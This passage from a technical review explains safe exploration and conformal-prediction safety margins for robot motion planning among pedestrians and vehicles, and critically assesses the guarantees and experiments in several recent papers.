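Berkenkamp and colleagues say their algorithm mostly suits problems with few parameters. The drone's two gains each had a range of 0.7, and the kernel treated settings more than about 0.05 to 0.1 apart as very different. Covering this range with cells 0.05 wide takes about 200 cells for two gains but 7.5 million for six. Safe exploration makes this harder than ordinary optimisation because the robot can only move outwards from known settings. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention work that looks for a few important directions among many parameters. A more direct solution is to keep most of the controller fixed and tune only a few gains, which suits many robots but rules out training a neural network from scratch.

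Learning-based MPC applies the same kind of bound to the robot's motion instead of its controller settings. An engineer provides a simple model of the dynamics, and a Gaussian process learns the difference between the predicted and actual movement. The planner chooses only plans for which every position within βσ of the prediction is clear of obstacles. Each plan must also end in a known safe state, as in the MPC methods that guard against infeasible plans.

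Uncertainty about the robot's position grows with each planned step. If each step adds an error of up to 2 cm, the position after ten steps may be off by up to 20 cm, or 32 cm if the dynamics also magnify existing errors by 10% per step. More data reduce the error at each step, so the robot can gradually plan closer to obstacles or further ahead. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that such methods need a model and a description of its uncertainty in advance, both accurate enough to support the guarantee. SafeOpt needs no model of the robot's motion, but it learns only from complete experiments.

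## Conformal prediction for planning among people and vehicles

The Gaussian-process guarantees depend on an assumption about how smooth an unknown function is. A robot that moves among people would need a similar assumption about how they walk, and nobody has a reliable one. Conformal prediction does not need such an assumption. It uses a motion predictor's errors on recorded trajectories to set a safety margin. The method works with any predictor and any error distribution, but the recorded situations have to resemble the new ones, which is hard to ensure when people react to the robot.

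### Ranking the errors

An engineer sets the margin in four steps:

1. Train a predictor, usually a neural network, on some of the recorded trajectories.
2. Run it on n other trajectories, the calibration set, and record the distance between the predicted and the actual position in each.
3. Sort the n errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin C, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, rounded up to a whole number.
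4. Keep the robot at least C further from each predicted position than it would have to be if the prediction were exact.

With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If the new error and the 99 recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new error has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds C only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

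The rule needs at least 1/δ − 1 trajectories, or 19 for δ = 0.05. With this minimum number, the margin is the largest error. C estimates the VaR of the prediction error, so it does not measure how far beyond C a person may stray.

### What the 95% means

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used this rule in an MPC planner. They point out that the probability covers the calibration data and the new situation together. The 95% is therefore an average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have collected. The coverage of one particular margin, meaning the share of new errors within it, may be higher or lower:

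| Calibration trajectories | Margin | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest error | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 0.7 points | Almost zero |

With 99 trajectories, about 44% of calibration sets give a margin that covers less than 95% of new errors. An engineer who wants confidence in the margin from a single calibration set can instead use the ranking rule for VaR, which sets the margin at the 98th smallest of the 99 errors. This margin covers at least 95% of new errors with about 96% confidence.

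The 95% is also an average over situations, called marginal coverage. Suppose 90% of the people a robot meets are adults and 10% are children, who move less predictably. A margin that covers 99% of adults and 59% of children has a marginal coverage of 95%. The engineer could calibrate separately for children, but the robot would have to recognise them reliably, and the calibration set would need to include at least 19 children.

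### From one moment to a whole run

An engineer can make the margins hold for a whole run by dividing δ among the steps with the union bound, as planners do for chance constraints. With 20 steps, each step has an allowed error probability of 0.25%. This raises the minimum number of calibration trajectories from 19 to 399, and with exactly 399, the margin at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

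Splitting δ this way often makes the margins wider than necessary. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated a predictor for three simulated pedestrians on 2,000 trajectories, with δ = 0.05 divided over 20 steps. Every error stayed within its margin in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, when only 95% was required.

Scoring the whole trajectory at once avoids the split. The engineer records only the largest error in each trajectory and applies the ranking rule to these maxima, so 19 trajectories are enough again. With several pedestrians, the score can be the largest error for any of them at any step.

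The drawback is that the margin is the same at every step, even though predictions further ahead have larger errors. Dividing each error by the typical error at that step, before taking the largest, makes the margin scale with the typical error. Suppose the typical error is 5 cm one step ahead and 1 m twenty steps ahead, and the ranking rule gives a score of 2.2. The margins are then 11 cm and 2.2 m. The typical errors must be estimated from trajectories outside the calibration set.

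Lindemann and colleagues prove that only the one-step forecasts matter for safety, because an MPC planner makes a new forecast at every step. If every one-step error stays within its margin and the planner finds a valid plan each time, the robot keeps a safe distance throughout the run. Splitting δ over the one-step forecasts therefore limits the risk of the whole run.

### A simulated intersection

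Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car had to cross an intersection used by four pedestrians. The pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. The team used 1,000 of the 2,600 recorded trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car drove for 30 seconds and replanned twice a second over a five-second horizon, with δ = 0.05.

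In one of the 100 test runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the required safety distance. The paper does not report collisions separately. Of the one-step errors, 99.985% were within their margins, above the required 99.83%.

Lindemann and colleagues say that this confirms their theorem, but the planner departed from it in three ways:

- Each run had 60 steps, but they divided δ over only 30 because calibration data were limited. Over 60 steps, the bound then allows a 10% risk. Dividing by 60 would have required 1,199 trajectories, so their 1,500 would have been enough.
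- The margins for each look-ahead time varied during the run, and they used the smallest.
- The planner could break the margins at a penalty, so that it always had a plan to follow.

The 100 runs are still useful as an ordinary test of the violation rate. If they were independent, the one violation gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 4.7%. This bound applies only to pedestrians who do not react to the car, because the pedestrian paths came from the recorded test set.

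### Choosing when to pass

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal margins to decide both where a robot should go and when. The planner divides the area into a grid. For each cell and time, it calculates the distance to the nearest predicted obstacle, and takes the share of calibration errors smaller than this distance as its confidence that the cell is safe. It then groups each cell's safe times into intervals, so the robot can wait for a doorway to clear instead of taking a detour.

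The guarantee for a whole path again comes from the union bound, so a path of 20 steps needs 99.75% confidence at each step to keep the total risk to 5%.

The planner can also lower its required confidence level when no path meets it. This weakens the guarantee by more than the drop in confidence level, because conformal coverage holds for a level chosen before seeing the forecast. A planner that accepts smaller margins in crowded scenes may be doing so where its forecasts are least accurate. Liang and colleagues show individual simulated runs, including one in which a planner without conformal margins collided, but report no success or collision rates.

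### When people react to the robot

The main objection to all these methods is that people respond to the robot. A pedestrian may cross in front of a slow car but wait if it speeds up, or stop if a robot comes too close. Trajectories recorded without the robot, or with a robot that behaved differently, are therefore not exchangeable with those the robot will encounter. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot does not affect how people move, which they consider approximately true for a cautious car.

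Collecting new data with the robot present does not solve this problem, because the margin computed from the new prediction errors changes the robot's path. People then react differently, and the errors change again. A smaller margin is particularly risky because the robot passes closer to people, where they are more likely to react.

### Adjusting the margin during the run

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no calibration set and no exchangeability. It uses errors from the current run and adjusts the margin after every step. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied it to MPC. They replace the fixed δ in the ranking rule with a level δₜ that changes as follows:

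δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its margin and 0 otherwise, and γ is a learning rate. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which tends to widen the margin. Each step without a miss raises the level by 0.0005, so 19 such steps offset one miss, and the miss rate settles at 5%. If the level falls to zero, the margin has to be infinite, or at least as large as the worst physically possible error.

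People may react in any way they like, and the long-run rate still holds. Adding up the updates shows that after T steps the share of misses is above δ by at most

(δ₀ + γ) / (γT)

where δ₀ is the starting level. With δ₀ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is 0.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 6 points after 100.

A guarantee on the long-run miss rate is much weaker than a limit on the risk of each run, because it does not restrict when the misses occur. A robot that used an infinite margin 95% of the time and no margin the rest of the time would meet a 5% target. For a robot that replans twice a second, a 5% rate means a miss every ten seconds on average.

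*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests a safety filter that blocks any action that could take a robot within the adaptive margins around pedestrians. In simulation, the robot crossed a grid among 35 to 200 pedestrians whose movements were replayed from real recordings. It kept the required distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time with the filter, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without it. With 200 pedestrians, the filtered robot was safe 95.1% of the time, but its smallest distance in a run averaged 0.25 grid cells, half the required distance, so at least half of the runs must have broken the limit at some point.

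The learning rate of 0.0008 also makes the guarantee slow to take effect. With a starting level of 0.05, the formula allows a miss rate of up to 68.5% over 100 steps. The pedestrians were recordings, so the experiment did not test the method with people who react.

### Margins that leave no way through

Adaptive margins can also grow until the planner has no valid plan. Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They compared adaptive margins with an earlier distributionally robust method and with a filter that assumes Gaussian errors. At δ = 0.025, the results were:

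| Method | Runs with a valid plan | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Distributionally robust | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| Gaussian filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

The adaptive method let the drone fly closest to the frisbee, but it failed to find a plan in about one run in six. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden jumps in the margin when the learning rate is too high. The success rate excludes these runs, so it overstates how well the method would work on a real drone without a backup controller.

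*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the margins as a check instead of a strict constraint. Its MPC planner penalises entering the margins but allows it if necessary. A separate check then compares the whole plan with the margins. If the plan fails, the robot looks for a manoeuvre that passes, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If there is none, it brakes anyway and records that it had no verified action.

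They also use a different update, which moves the margin itself up or down and adds a correction for accumulated misses. In a simulated crowd of eight people walking in random directions, the update made a large difference:

| Margin update | Reached the goal | Collisions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive rule | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Without the correction for past misses | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
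| Full update | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

With the new margins, the robot reached its goal but was no safer. The main comparison had ten runs per setting, and the same planner collided in 10% of the runs with this kind of crowd, so these collision rates may differ by only one run.

Part of the difficulty may come from how Guo and colleagues combine errors. They square the errors for all pedestrians, add them up and take the square root. If 12 pedestrians each have an error of 20 cm, the result is 69 cm, and the robot has to keep that margin from each of them. Using the largest single error, 20 cm, would support the same guarantee.

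That guarantee limits the share of time steps with too little clearance. The limit is the sum of δ, the share of steps with undetected pedestrians, the share with no verified action, and a term that falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the tuning constant in that last term is 1, the term is still 0.23 after 1,000 steps. The paper does not report how often the robot had no verified action, so its experiments do not show what the total limit would be.

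Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot with a camera and lidar, and consider this initial evidence that it is practical, but they do not report how many trials they ran or how many collisions occurred. An earlier paper, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), tests a learned policy on a small wheeled robot and reports safe behaviour outdoors in sparse and dense crowds. Both papers show that conformal margins can be used on real robots, but neither establishes how often those robots collide.

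Liang and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both approaches in a second planner, which compares recent errors with the calibration errors and switches to adaptive margins if the two distributions clearly differ. But a comparison over a short period can miss a real difference, and the robot has to drive among people while it collects the recent errors.

### Limiting how much people can react

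Another approach keeps the calibration data and enlarges the margin to allow for reactions to the robot. If the robot's presence changes the probability of any event by at most d, coverage falls by at most d. With d = 0.03, calibrating at δ = 0.02 instead of 0.05 restores 95% coverage and requires at least 49 trajectories. If d is 0.05 or more, no finite margin can guarantee 95%. Lindemann and colleagues suggested a correction of this kind but did not test it.

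Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead limit how far people's paths can shift. Their method works in rounds:

1. Start with a margin wide enough to be safe, and plan the robot's actions with it.
2. Carry out the plan many times and find the margin q that the recorded errors require.
3. Add β times the largest change in any action between the old plan and the new one. The constant β limits how far a person's path can shift for a given change in the robot's actions.
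4. Plan with the new margin and repeat.

If β is 0.8 m per m/s and the new plan changes the robot's speed by up to 0.5 m/s, the margin is q plus 0.4 m. Because the new plan depends on the margin, the method must solve for both together. The amount added to q shrinks as the plans become more alike.

The test simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that ignores this reaction. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage of the pedestrian's whole path, with 95% confidence. The method maintained the target coverage while its margin shrank to about 0.78. Recalibrating without the allowance for reactions caused coverage to drop to almost zero in the early rounds, though it recovered once the margin had stabilised. Coverage also fell to almost zero with fixed margins of about 0.54.

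These figures show how badly ordinary conformal prediction can fail when people react, but they are not collision rates. The simulated pedestrian left the predicted region by moving away from the car, which is not necessarily dangerous. In a second test, each method controlled one of six simulated quadcopters and avoided collisions in every run. The other five had learned to avoid collisions themselves.

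The quadcopter test also has a gap in its guarantee, which is meant to cover all five other quadcopters at once. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate a 90% margin for each one and use the largest, but each could still leave its region in a different 10% of runs, so joint coverage could be as low as 50%. Calibrating on the largest error among the five in each run would fix this.

For real pedestrians, β is the hardest part to justify, because it requires that a small change in the robot's actions cause only a small change in a person's path. But a slightly faster approach may make someone wait instead of crossing, which can shift their position by several metres. The method also needs many runs of the same scene in every round. Its guarantee for the car applies to a plan fixed before the run, so the car cannot respond if the pedestrian does something unexpected.

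Simulated pedestrians are easier to obtain than real ones, and *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) alternates between planning the robot's path and recalibrating on simulated pedestrians who react to the latest plan. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, gives conditions under which a similar process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, Binny's method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The resulting margins are valid for the simulated people, but real people may react differently.

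Testing the robot directly avoids having to model people's reactions, because every trial includes them. The engineer chooses a margin by any of these methods, runs the robot among real people under supervision, and bounds the violation rate from the number of violations, as for any other failure. The bound holds only for the margin tested, because people may react differently to a robot that passes closer.
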